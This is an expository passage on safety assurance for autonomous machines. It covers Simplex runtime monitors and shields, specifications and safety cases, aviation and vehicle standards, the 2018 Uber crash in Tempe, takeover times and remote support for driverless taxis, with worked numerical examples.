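The monitor also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it checks ten times a second, the robot and the person can come 0.36 metres closer before the next check. If the monitor measures a gap of 3.5 metres and does not act, the gap can shrink to 3.14 metres by the next check, which is too little. The Simplex rule therefore tests the predicted next state, which here means handing over at up to 3.78 metres.

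Now suppose that someone has spilled water, and the robot brakes at only 1 m/s². The distances, without the allowance for checks, change as follows:

| Robot's speed | Dry floor, braking 2 m/s² | Wet floor, braking 1 m/s² |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 m/s | 3.42 m | 6.02 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.67 m | 2.72 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.98 m | 1.45 m |

A robot that kept using the dry-floor limit at full speed would start braking 2.6 metres too late. The monitor would have followed its rule, and the proof behind the rule would contain no mistake, but the proof's assumption about braking would be false. The robot can keep the 3.42-metre limit by slowing to about 1.2 metres per second if it detects the weaker braking before it meets the person, for example by testing its brakes on an empty stretch of floor.

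### Blocking unsafe actions during learning

Shielding applies the same idea to single actions. A shield is a program that checks each action a learning system chooses and blocks or corrects any that would break a safety rule. Engineers usually write the rule in temporal logic, the notation used for the handover formula. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) groups shields with Simplex as ways to surround a controller that may be unsafe with trusted components.

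A small example shows how far ahead a shield has to look. A robot is learning to park in front of a wall. Once a second it chooses a speed of 0, 1 or 2 metres per second, no more than 1 away from its previous speed, and then travels at the chosen speed for that second. It is now moving at 1 metre per second and is 2 metres from the wall. It has three options:

- Speed 0: it stays 2 metres from the wall. The shield allows this.
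- Speed 1: it ends 1 metre from the wall and can stop at the next step. The shield allows this too.
- Speed 2: it just reaches the wall without hitting it. But its slowest possible speed at the next step is 1, so it will then drive into the wall. The shield blocks this action.

A shield that checked only one second ahead would allow the third option, so engineers calculate in advance all the states from which the robot can always avoid the wall. The shield permits only actions that lead to one of those states. From 3 metres away, the robot may choose speed 2, because it can slow to 1 and then to 0 just in time.

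Seshia and colleagues had proposed the same kind of calculation for safe exploration. A shield that blocks the release command unless the sensors report a grip would let the learning robot in the table-leg example try every other action without first having to drop a leg. A leg could still fall if the grip sensor was wrong.

Shielding can also distort what the system learns. If the parking robot chooses speed 2 and the shield changes this to speed 1, the robot may receive a good reward and credit it to speed 2. Engineers can avoid this by recording the action the robot took, or by offering it only the permitted actions. Either way, the robot may never learn that speed 2 makes it hit the wall, so removing the shield after training would be dangerous.

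In 2026, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* proposed a similar gate for changes that AI agents try to make to cloud computing systems. The gate can strictly enforce who must approve a change. But the judgment behind each approval is only probably right, because no formula defines a harmful change the way a distance defines a collision.

### A standard for aircraft

In 2017, before the workshops began, the international standards organisation ASTM published the first edition of a runtime assurance standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*. This edition covered only unmanned aircraft. ASTM meant it to help applicants give aviation authorities evidence that a runtime assurance system would keep an aircraft's flight behaviour acceptably safe, even if the aircraft contained complex functions. Topcu and colleagues cited this edition with approval.

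Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who included engineers from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explained the reasoning behind the revision of ASTM's runtime assurance standard. The new edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is no longer restricted to unmanned aircraft. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, such as commercial off-the-shelf products.

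That is a substantial concession for a field that usually requires evidence about every piece of software. The evidence must instead cover the monitor and the backup, and an authority still has to accept the result. One panel at the first workshop had also asked that standards for autonomy be free, but ASTM sells this one for $104.

### Shared sensors, missing fallbacks and needless stops

The calculation for the warehouse robot assumed that the monitor has the person's correct position. If the monitor gets this position from the same neural network as the main controller, one mistake by the network makes both fail. If the network doesn't detect someone carrying a large box, it will report an empty aisle, so the main controller will keep the robot moving and the monitor won't intervene.

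A second copy of the network doesn't help, because it will make the same mistake. Suppose a detector misses one person in 1,000. Two detectors with independent errors would both miss the same person only one time in a million, but two identical ones would still miss one in 1,000. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. The robot could add a laser scanner that measures the distance to anything solid without classifying it. The errors would still not be fully independent, since thick dust can affect both a camera and a laser.

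Independent evidence can come from unexpected sources. At the first workshop, John Launchbury of Galois suggested that a vehicle whose satellite navigation places it in the United States should treat that position as suspect if every radio station is in Arabic. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, described a car about to pull out and pass a bus at a green light. The bus hides a pedestrian, but a vehicle across the street has a clear view and could share it. Humphrey and colleagues record the objections that the other vehicle may deliberately send false information, that its messages may be insecure, and that both vehicles need to agree precisely on where they are.

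Even a perfect monitor needs a safe fallback to switch to. Stopping is a good one for a warehouse robot, although the formula assumes that a person who walks into a stationary robot comes to no harm. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. The backup for these machines has to be a capable controller itself, which makes it hard to verify.

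Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that engineers don't have to prove a backup controller safe in advance if the system checks the backup's plans as it runs. Before every step, a warehouse robot could have its backup compute a complete plan to stop, simulate that plan, and let the main controller act only if the plan ends safely. If the next plan fails the test, the robot carries out the last one that passed. They proved that their design is safe, and in one case study it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. But the method needs a safe plan to start with, and it can't produce one for an aircraft already too close to a mountain.

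Caution also slows robots down. In a warehouse where people often walk within 3.42 metres of the robot, it would rarely reach full speed. Humphreys made the same point about driverless cars with the phrase "cooperate, crawl, or crash". In his view, they must either share data to remove blind spots or drive uncomfortably slowly, at less than about 25 miles per hour.

Filtering out false alarms adds to the delay. Suppose the monitor takes ten readings a second and 1% of them wrongly show a person close by. If the errors are independent, the robot will brake unnecessarily about once every ten seconds. Waiting for three such readings in a row would cut this to about once in 28 hours. But the wait adds 0.2 seconds, during which the robot and a real person come 0.72 metres closer, so the limit at full speed rises from 3.42 to 4.14 metres. In practice, errors are rarely independent, because a shiny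 pillar that causes one false reading will probably make the next one false too.

Recent research tries to make the limits less cautious without making them less safe. An earlier design, Neural Simplex, passed some information from the safe controller to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. *Synergistic Simplex* extends this cooperation to perception. Another option is a filter that uses an optimisation program to adjust the main controller's command gradually instead of switching to a backup. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026), such filters introduce chattering, where the commands jump rapidly back and forth.

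Jäger and colleagues kept the switch but gave it several verified backups to choose from. For each backup, engineers work out in advance the states from which it can bring the robot back under control. While the robot drives, the system combines these sets to suit the current conditions, which gives the main controller more freedom than a single backup would. The system kept a path-following mobile robot safe in two tests, one with deliberate faults and one with a main controller that had learned by imitating examples. Following a path is a fairly mild test, however, because the robot doesn't have to avoid anything moving towards it.

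## 2020 to 2024: writing specifications and arguing that a system is safe enough

Between 2020 and 2024, several research groups treated writing specifications as the first problem to solve. A monitor, for example, can stop a warehouse robot in time only if its engineers have defined "too close". One short formula is enough for a robot that brakes in a straight line, but most of what people expect from an autonomous system has no formula.

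The fullest account came from Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, a UK research programme with six projects and a coordinating hub. Its researchers discussed the problem at a workshop in September 2021, and Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues published the results in January 2024 as *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*. They point out that formal verification, runtime monitoring, testing and automatic design all need a specification, which defines what a proof must show and what counts as passing a test.

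Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, also call precise, consistent and complete requirements a prerequisite for verification. When a person makes the decisions, others expect "reasonable" behaviour without anyone having to write down what that means. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2021) had raised the same concern in *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, reporting that it was unclear how to derive the legal, ethical and social requirements that an autonomous system should meet.

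### Four classes of system

Abeywickrama and colleagues sorted autonomous systems by the number of machines and by whether people work with them:

| Class | Example | What is hard to specify |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | Driverless car | Acceptable driving, and what other road users may do |
| One machine | Drone | What to do in situations beyond its training |
| Several machines | Robot swarm | Group behaviour that emerges from many small interactions |
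| One machine assisting a person | Care robot, diagnostic software | How to infer what the person wants, and what an opaque model should do |
| Several machines working with people | Disaster relief | Cooperation with different kinds of responder, and the security of shared data |

Swarms show why it isn't enough to specify each part of a system. An engineer can write conventional requirements for every robot in a swarm, but users care whether the group covers the search area, and no single robot has that property.

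Specifications can also leave out things that people take for granted. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. A program that designs controllers automatically will account for the worst case, including walls that move and hit the robot, so it will report that no controller can meet the requirement. The problem becomes solvable once an engineer adds to the specification that walls stay still.

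Even a complete set of safety rules may not describe good behaviour. In a market square full of people crossing the road, the safest policy for a driverless car is to wait until the way is clear, which may take hours. Human drivers creep forward instead. A specification that allows this has to define how slowly the car must move and how close it may get to people, and the written rules of the road are little help.

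The article identifies ten challenges across these classes but doesn't rank them. It leaves translating requirements into formal logic to later work.

### A traffic rule as a formula

Traffic law gives specification writers a set of existing rules to start from, but those rules were written for people. Under Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, drivers who have overtaken should return to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. Driving instructors spend much of their time explaining what such phrases mean in particular cases.

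The duty to keep a safe distance is easier to translate. German law requires drivers, as a general rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop safely if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a paper about automated driving, turns this into a minimum distance, which in rearranged form is:

d = v²/(2a) − u²/(2b) + vt

Here v is the car's speed, a its strongest braking and t its reaction time, while u and b are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle in front. The formula takes the car's stopping distance, calculated as for the warehouse robot, and subtracts the other vehicle's braking distance. In temporal logic, a simplified version of the rule is:

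G (vehicle ahead ⟹ gap > d)

A computer can check this at every moment of a drive. Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, and the car reacts in half a second:

| Car's braking | Braking of vehicle in front | Minimum distance d |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 10 m |
| 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 25 m |
| 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² | −5 m |

The last row could describe a car behind a heavily loaded lorry. A negative minimum means that any gap is acceptable, so a car one metre behind the lorry meets the requirement. If the lorry braked hard, the car would hit it, because the lorry starts to slow half a second earlier and the gap shrinks by about 1.7 metres before the car, which has stronger brakes, slows to the lorry's speed. The formula does not account for this because it compares only where the two vehicles would stop. An engineer can fix the formula by checking the gap throughout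 the manoeuvre, but a proof that the car obeys the original formula would not reveal the mistake.

The formula also leaves out other parts of the law. The legal duty applies "generally", which leaves room for exceptions, but G allows none. If another driver cuts in and leaves a gap of five metres, the car immediately breaks the formula. Engineers can allow it a few seconds to drop back, but the legal rule doesn't set that time or the values of a, b and t. Engineers have to choose them in advance, whereas a judge can decide afterwards whether a distance was reasonable.

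Researchers have made uneven progress on other rules. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) compares earlier attempts, several of which covered safe distance. One of the first detailed analyses followed an international road-traffic convention that doesn't mention the zipper merge, where cars from two lanes take turns, so the analysis left it out. According to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), later work covers selected German laws on motorways and junctions, as well as some rules for ships.

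### Contracts between components

A rule for the whole car doesn't specify what a sensor supplier must deliver. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Measuring this directly would mean putting an unverified car on the road for a very long time. Engineers instead derive requirements for the sensors, control software and brakes that together achieve the target.

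An *assume-guarantee contract* for a component states an assumption A about its inputs and surroundings and a guarantee G about its output. If A holds, G will hold. Engineers chain contracts together by showing that one component's guarantee satisfies the next component's assumption.

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, use an automatic emergency braking system as their example. With illustrative numbers for a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second, the contracts could be:

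1. Perception: if the vehicle ahead is wide enough and the air is clear, the distance estimate is correct to within 1 metre.
2. Control: if the estimate is below 32 metres, the software commands full braking.
3. Brakes: if the command arrives, the car begins to slow within 0.2 seconds, at 8 m/s² or more.

The estimate may be a metre too high, so the command could come as late as 31 metres from the vehicle. The car travels 4 metres before the brakes act and another 25 metres while stopping. It therefore stops with at least 2 metres to spare.

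The system that Vin and colleagues describe uses a radar, a laser and a camera to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if that vehicle has a certain width. The laser has a guarantee for air free of rain and snow, and the camera, which relies on machine learning, has none. The software uses the median, or middle, reading. If two readings are accurate, the median is too, because it either is one of them or lies between them. For example, if the vehicle is 30 metres away and the radar reads 30.4, the laser 29.8 and the camera 55, the software uses 30.4 and the car brakes.

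When it starts to snow, the laser wrongly reports 60 metres. The median becomes 55, so the control software doesn't brake and the car hits the vehicle. No component has broken its contract. The perception contract didn't cover snow, the software received an estimate above 32 metres, and the brakes received no command. The chain was logically correct, but its guarantee depended on an assumption about the air that was false in snow.

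Engineers can avoid relying on that assumption by testing the conditions it excludes. Vin and colleagues prove the perception contract for conditions in which the sensor guarantees hold, and run all their simulated tests in the others. If the proof covers 70% of driving conditions and the tests show failures in at most 1% of the rest, the overall failure rate is at most 0.3%. In two case studies, on emergency braking and a drone, this gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. The result still depends on the manufacturers' guarantees being true and on snow being about as common in the simulator as in reality.

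*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides a system in a similar way. Established model-checking methods can analyse the controller and the vehicle's motion, while assumptions represent the neural network and its sensor, which are difficult to analyse.

Researchers often leave such assumptions vague. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. They found that the papers often underspecified assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly.

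### A safety case for a warehouse robot

Contracts suit requirements that engineers can state exactly. The argument for using a machine also depends on test results, maintenance and human judgement, which an assurance case brings together. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the aftermath of industrial disasters in Britain, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

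A short safety case for the warehouse robot might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is acceptably safe among trained staff on a dry floor | The engineers have found every serious hazard and reduced its risk enough | Hazard list, reviewed with warehouse staff |
| It will not run into a walking person | It needs 3.42 metres to stop and begins braking by then | Stopping-distance calculation, proof about the monitor |
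| Its brakes slow it by at least 2 m/s² | It measures its braking at every stop and slows down if the brakes weaken | Tests with a full load and worn tyres |
| It detects people in time | The camera and laser scanner rarely fail together | Test encounters, including people carrying large boxes |
| The floor stays dry | Staff close an aisle after a spill | Inspection records |

The middle column gives the reason the evidence supports the claim. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this link a warrant in the 1950s, and most notations for safety cases build on his work. In the most common one, Goal Structuring Notation, the claims are arranged as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

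A safety case usually can't make its conclusion certain, as a mathematical proof can. "Acceptably safe" also needs a definition. A common test in Britain is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, so engineers have to weigh further improvements against their cost.

### AMLAS: an argument for one learned component

The claim that the robot detects people in time is the hardest to support, because it depends on a neural network. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for this part of a safety case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, each of which produces evidence and a section of the argument:

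1. Scoping: decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet.
2. Requirements: translate these into properties that engineers can measure.
3. Data: define, collect and check the training and test data.
4. Learning: train the model and record why the developers chose it.
5. Verification: test the model on data that the developers have not used.
6. Deployment: install the model in the system and test the two together.

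The stages form a loop. If the model fails verification, the engineers may have to collect more data or reconsider the requirements.

The translation in stage 2 is the specification problem again. In the York example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. Engineers translate this into requirements for the network, which must locate each person to within 5 pixels and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose and in a defined range of lighting. They then have to show, through expert review or simulation, that a network with these properties would make the car safe enough.

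The requirement of 0.93 accuracy leaves a lot unspecified. If accuracy means the share of images the network judges correctly, and only 5% of test images contain a person, a network that always reports an empty road scores 0.95 and passes. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, and note that some errors have worse consequences than others. A car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 30 will annoy the drivers behind it, but misreading the sign as 70 may kill someone.

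Stage 3 requires data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. In a study of eye disease, a model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements over the labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

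AMLAS produces a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence for a single component. AMLAS mainly covers networks that engineers train on labelled data before use, and it assumes that someone else has correctly worked out the safety requirements for the whole system. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method for systems that learn from rewards.

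### UL 4600 and certification

UL 4600 is the main standard for whole vehicles that is built around a safety case. It first appeared in 2020, and the third edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who led its development, described it as requirements and "safety lessons learned" that shape the contents of a safety case, according to Underwriters Laboratories. The standard lists topics that developers must consider and requires them to add any others that matter for their vehicle, but it doesn't prescribe a technology. Developers assess their own work, and independent assessors check it too, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains.

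UL calls these requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so meeting them does not by itself show that a vehicle is safe. The standard requires little more than a plan for security, and it excludes the risks that arise when a human driver supervises the system or takes over from it, which Bainbridge had identified as a major difficulty in 1983.

Carmakers still use older standards alongside UL 4600. ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but perform inadequately, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) calls these two insufficient for self-driving cars at SAE levels 3 to 5, and adds UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083.

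Aviation regulators have approached learned components step by step. The European regulator, EASA, started with applications that assist a person, in what *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes as the agency's first usable guidance on safety-related machine learning. In March 2024 EASA issued a second version that added another level of application (listed in the references of *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, 2025). Both versions are concept papers that give applicants an idea of what evidence to prepare. Abeywickrama and colleagues noted in January 2024 that existing aviation standards did not cover the kinds of machine learning that developers were using to make drones autonomous.

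### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military reconnaissance aircraft, was lost over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe and missed the main dangers.

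Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and other papers that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. The warehouse robot's engineers, for instance, might run thousands of test encounters with people who walk, stand or carry boxes. An engineer trying to prove the robot dangerous would be more likely to think of someone crouching to tie a shoelace. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

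Some methods for arguing that a system is safe include a search for objections. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that engineers document every doubt and how they resolved it, and that they consider writing a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. Hawkins proposes that developers stop after each level of the argument to look for challenges. For example, a report that a robot has hit someone would directly contradict the claim that it is safe, while finding that every test took place in bright light would weaken the evidence for that claim without disproving it. Independent reviewers then examine the whole case.

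Hawkins demonstrates the method on an insulin pump, but the example doesn't test whether the method reduces bias. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search for objections can also suffer from confirmation bias. Engineers who overlooked shoelaces when planning the tests may overlook them again when listing their doubts.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, questioned whether this bias is specific to safety cases. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, he asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it too (Ladkin, 2014). The question is fair, but it doesn't show that either group avoids the bias.

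In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. They reject the common criticism that engineers write safety cases only after development has finished, because this isn't always true. They found the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, consisting mostly of interviews, anecdotes and literature reviews. All three work at York, where much of the method originated, so they had reason to judge it favourably. They also point out that few other safety practices have better evidence, and that safety cases should be compared with alternatives such as detailed rules that every product must follow. Nobody has made that comparison rigorously, so Leveson's criticism is plausible but doesn't show that replacing safety cases would make systems safer.

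### Two agendas from 2024

In April 2024, participants in a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computing research, spent part of it discussing when a system is safe enough. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, lists 38 participants, including engineers from Waymo, Nvidia, Bosch and Siemens, so companies had a much larger role than in the CCC workshops.

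The participants knew of no widely accepted number that would show a driverless car to be safe enough. A comparison with a competent human driver is intuitive and may help investigators after a crash, but the participants doubted that anyone could build a complete model of such a driver for use beforehand. They also thought that a better average was not enough. Suppose driverless cars reduced a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 80, while pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30. Pedestrians would be in more danger even though the average had improved.

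The uncertainty of a forecast also matters. A forecast of 80 deaths is a weaker basis for approval if the true number could easily be 200 than if the forecast is probably right to within 10. One proposal was to use the safety case as a starting estimate and update it with data from the road. This requires engineers to express their confidence in an argument as a number. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of doing so gives trustworthy results.

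Troubitsyna and colleagues also explain why learned components are so hard to certify. Engineers know how metal fatigues and how ordinary software goes wrong, so they know what to test, but they have no comparable theory of how a neural network fails. The participants therefore suggested gaining experience first in applications where a failure would do little harm.

Leahy and colleagues published their agenda in November 2024 on behalf of a working group of the IEEE's robotics society. They wanted standard ways to write ethical, legal and social requirements, and ways to connect what a machine perceives, decides and does. They also wanted better methods for recognising when a machine's model of its surroundings is wrong. Both groups thought engineers must learn to break requirements for a whole system into requirements for its parts, but they differed on three points.

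The first difference is about machine learning. Leahy and colleagues call AI "somewhat orthogonal" to the verification of autonomous systems and leave it mostly to others, but the Dagstuhl participants considered the safety of learned components a central problem. The emergency braking example supports the Dagstuhl view, because engineers can prove the control contract and measure the brakes, so most of the remaining doubt is about perception.

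They also disagreed about what formal methods could achieve. The Dagstuhl participants thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible, and preferred to use proofs for planners, monitors and the limits placed around a network. Their judgement was reasonable for the large networks that interpret camera images but too pessimistic for small ones, since Katz and colleagues had proved properties of the collision-avoidance networks seven years earlier.

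Leahy and colleagues insisted that researchers must be able to verify these systems before they enter daily life, "not after". The Dagstuhl participants expected some uncertainty to remain at that point and wanted assessment to continue for as long as a vehicle is in use. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Leahy and colleagues also expected a machine's surroundings to change. They suggested that an autonomous system might one day run new tests and update its own verification, and added that someone would then have to verify the part that does this.

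## 2015 to 2026: from supervising a machine to working in a team with it

UL 4600 leaves out the risks that arise when a person supervises a machine or takes over from it. Human-factors specialists wrote a separate series of agendas about these risks. They proposed that designers design the person's role and the machine together, as a team, instead of adding a human supervisor to a finished machine. They call this *human-autonomy teaming*, in which people and autonomous systems depend on each other and coordinate to do a task.

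### Why people lose track of an automatic system

The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) appeared in the same month as the CCC's white papers. Mica Endsley wrote it as the service's chief scientist. She is known for research on *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is going on. Its three levels are perceiving the things that matter, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next. In the table-leg handover, the worker might see that the robot's fingers are still closed, understand that its sensors have failed to detect the grip, and expect the robot to end the attempt when time runs out.

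People who oversee automation tend to lose this awareness, partly because attention fades during monitoring, as Bainbridge had argued in 1983. Endsley also blamed displays that provide little feedback, and noted that people take in less when they only watch than when they act. The operator is then "out of the loop", slow to notice a problem and slow to work out its cause. Endsley turned these findings into design advice:

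- Improve the display before adding automation, and then automate as little as the task requires.
- Let the machine gather information and carry out tasks, but be cautious about letting it choose between options.
- Have it criticise a plan after the person has made one. If it recommends a plan first, a bad recommendation can mislead the person.
- Avoid long queues of automatic steps and large numbers of operating modes, because people lose track of both.

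Endsley also proposed "flexible autonomy", in which control of each function passes between the person and the machine during a mission, usually when the person decides. The machine would take over on its own only if the person could not act in time, as when an F-16 is about to hit the ground. The plan kept the levels of automation that the Defense Science Board had wanted to abandon three years earlier, but it set them separately for each function and let them change, which met one of the board's objections.

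Flexible autonomy depends on handovers that are "smooth, simple and seamless". A fatal crash in 2018 showed how badly a handover can go.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last six seconds. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

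| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---:|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" several times | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
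| 1.2 | Returns to "bicycle", predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1.0 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Begins to steer |

The sensors detected the woman early, but the software failed to predict where she was going. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It treated any object classified as "other" as stationary and usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

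Uber had also limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up. Under these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres from her, so a correct prediction at that point would have left room to stop. When the software finally predicted a collision, about 22 metres remained, but stopping would have taken at least 27 metres even if the brakes had reached the limit instantly.

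The system then waited for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The operator was supposed to notice the danger during that second, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. Afterwards, the system was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely, not if it would just make the impact less severe.

The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. According to the NTSB, she was looking down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. The investigators concluded that she was distracted by her phone and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They called such distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. They also faulted Uber's risk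 assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to counter complacency. Uber had previously cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

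In the Simplex architecture, a monitor detects danger and hands control to a backup. Uber's operator had to be both the monitor and the backup, on a familiar route where intervention was rarely necessary. The investigators thought an attentive operator could have helped, so the crash doesn't prove that people can never do this job. But Uber relied on the operator's continuous attention without an effective way to maintain it or a timely alarm when it lapsed.

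### How long a driver needs to take over

An earlier alarm helps only if the driver has enough time to respond. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long drivers take when nothing is urgent. In a simulator, 26 people rode in an automated car at 70 miles per hour, both with and without a magazine to read, and took control when the car asked them to:

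| Driver's activity | Median time | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Watching the road | 4.6 s | 2.0 s | 25.7 s |
| Reading | 6.1 s | 3.2 s | 21.0 s |

At that speed, the car travels about 190 metres in the median time for drivers who were reading and more than 600 metres in the slowest time. A designer who allowed only the median time would give half of those drivers too little time.

People can respond faster in an emergency, but not necessarily well. In another simulator experiment, *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. The drivers with the shorter warning decided sooner, but their decisions were generally worse. A hand on the wheel therefore doesn't show that the driver has regained situation awareness. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for the driver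 to take over or regain situation awareness.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its *Fleet response* (2024) describes how remote workers help when a car's software is uncertain about a situation, such as which lanes are closed at roadworks. The car contacts a worker, who looks at its camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. The software weighs this advice along with its other information and continues to control the car.

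This arrangement avoids two of the problems in Tempe. The worker doesn't have to watch an uneventful drive for hours, because the car requests help when it needs it. Nor does the worker have to grab the controls within a second, because the car can usually slow down or stop while it waits. But a driverless taxi must detect when it needs help, and it must handle emergencies itself. Uber's software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds in advance, which was too little time for a remote worker to understand the scene and reply.

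Remote help also lets one person support many cars. Cruise, a rival company that has since closed its taxi service, reported in 2023 that its cars received help 2 to 4% of the time, with about one worker for every 15 to 20 cars. If 20 cars each need help 3% of the time, independently of one another, at least two will need it at once about 12% of the time, so a shared pool of workers can usually handle the requests.

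A single event can cause many cars to request help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a worker. There were so many requests that a backlog built up, and Waymo acknowledged that the delays had added to congestion. Blocking a junction is much less serious than hitting someone, but stationary cars can hold up ambulances and fire engines. A company that plans its staffing for an average day may have too few workers when a whole city has the same problem.

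### Trust that is too high or too low

*Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), the second volume of the Air Force's agenda, appeared a year after the crash. It treated trust as something designers should match to a system's reliability, since people with too much trust may fail to catch the system's mistakes and people with too little may not use it when it would help.

One of their examples of excessive trust is a DC-10 airliner that touched down halfway along the runway at Kennedy Airport in New York, about 50 knots too fast. An automatic throttle had probably failed, and the crew apparently were not monitoring their speed. In another, a DC-10 flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica after its crew loaded incorrect navigation data. "Overtrust" describes the first case better, because a glance at the airspeed would have revealed the throttle problem, while an error in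 stored coordinates is much harder for a crew to notice.

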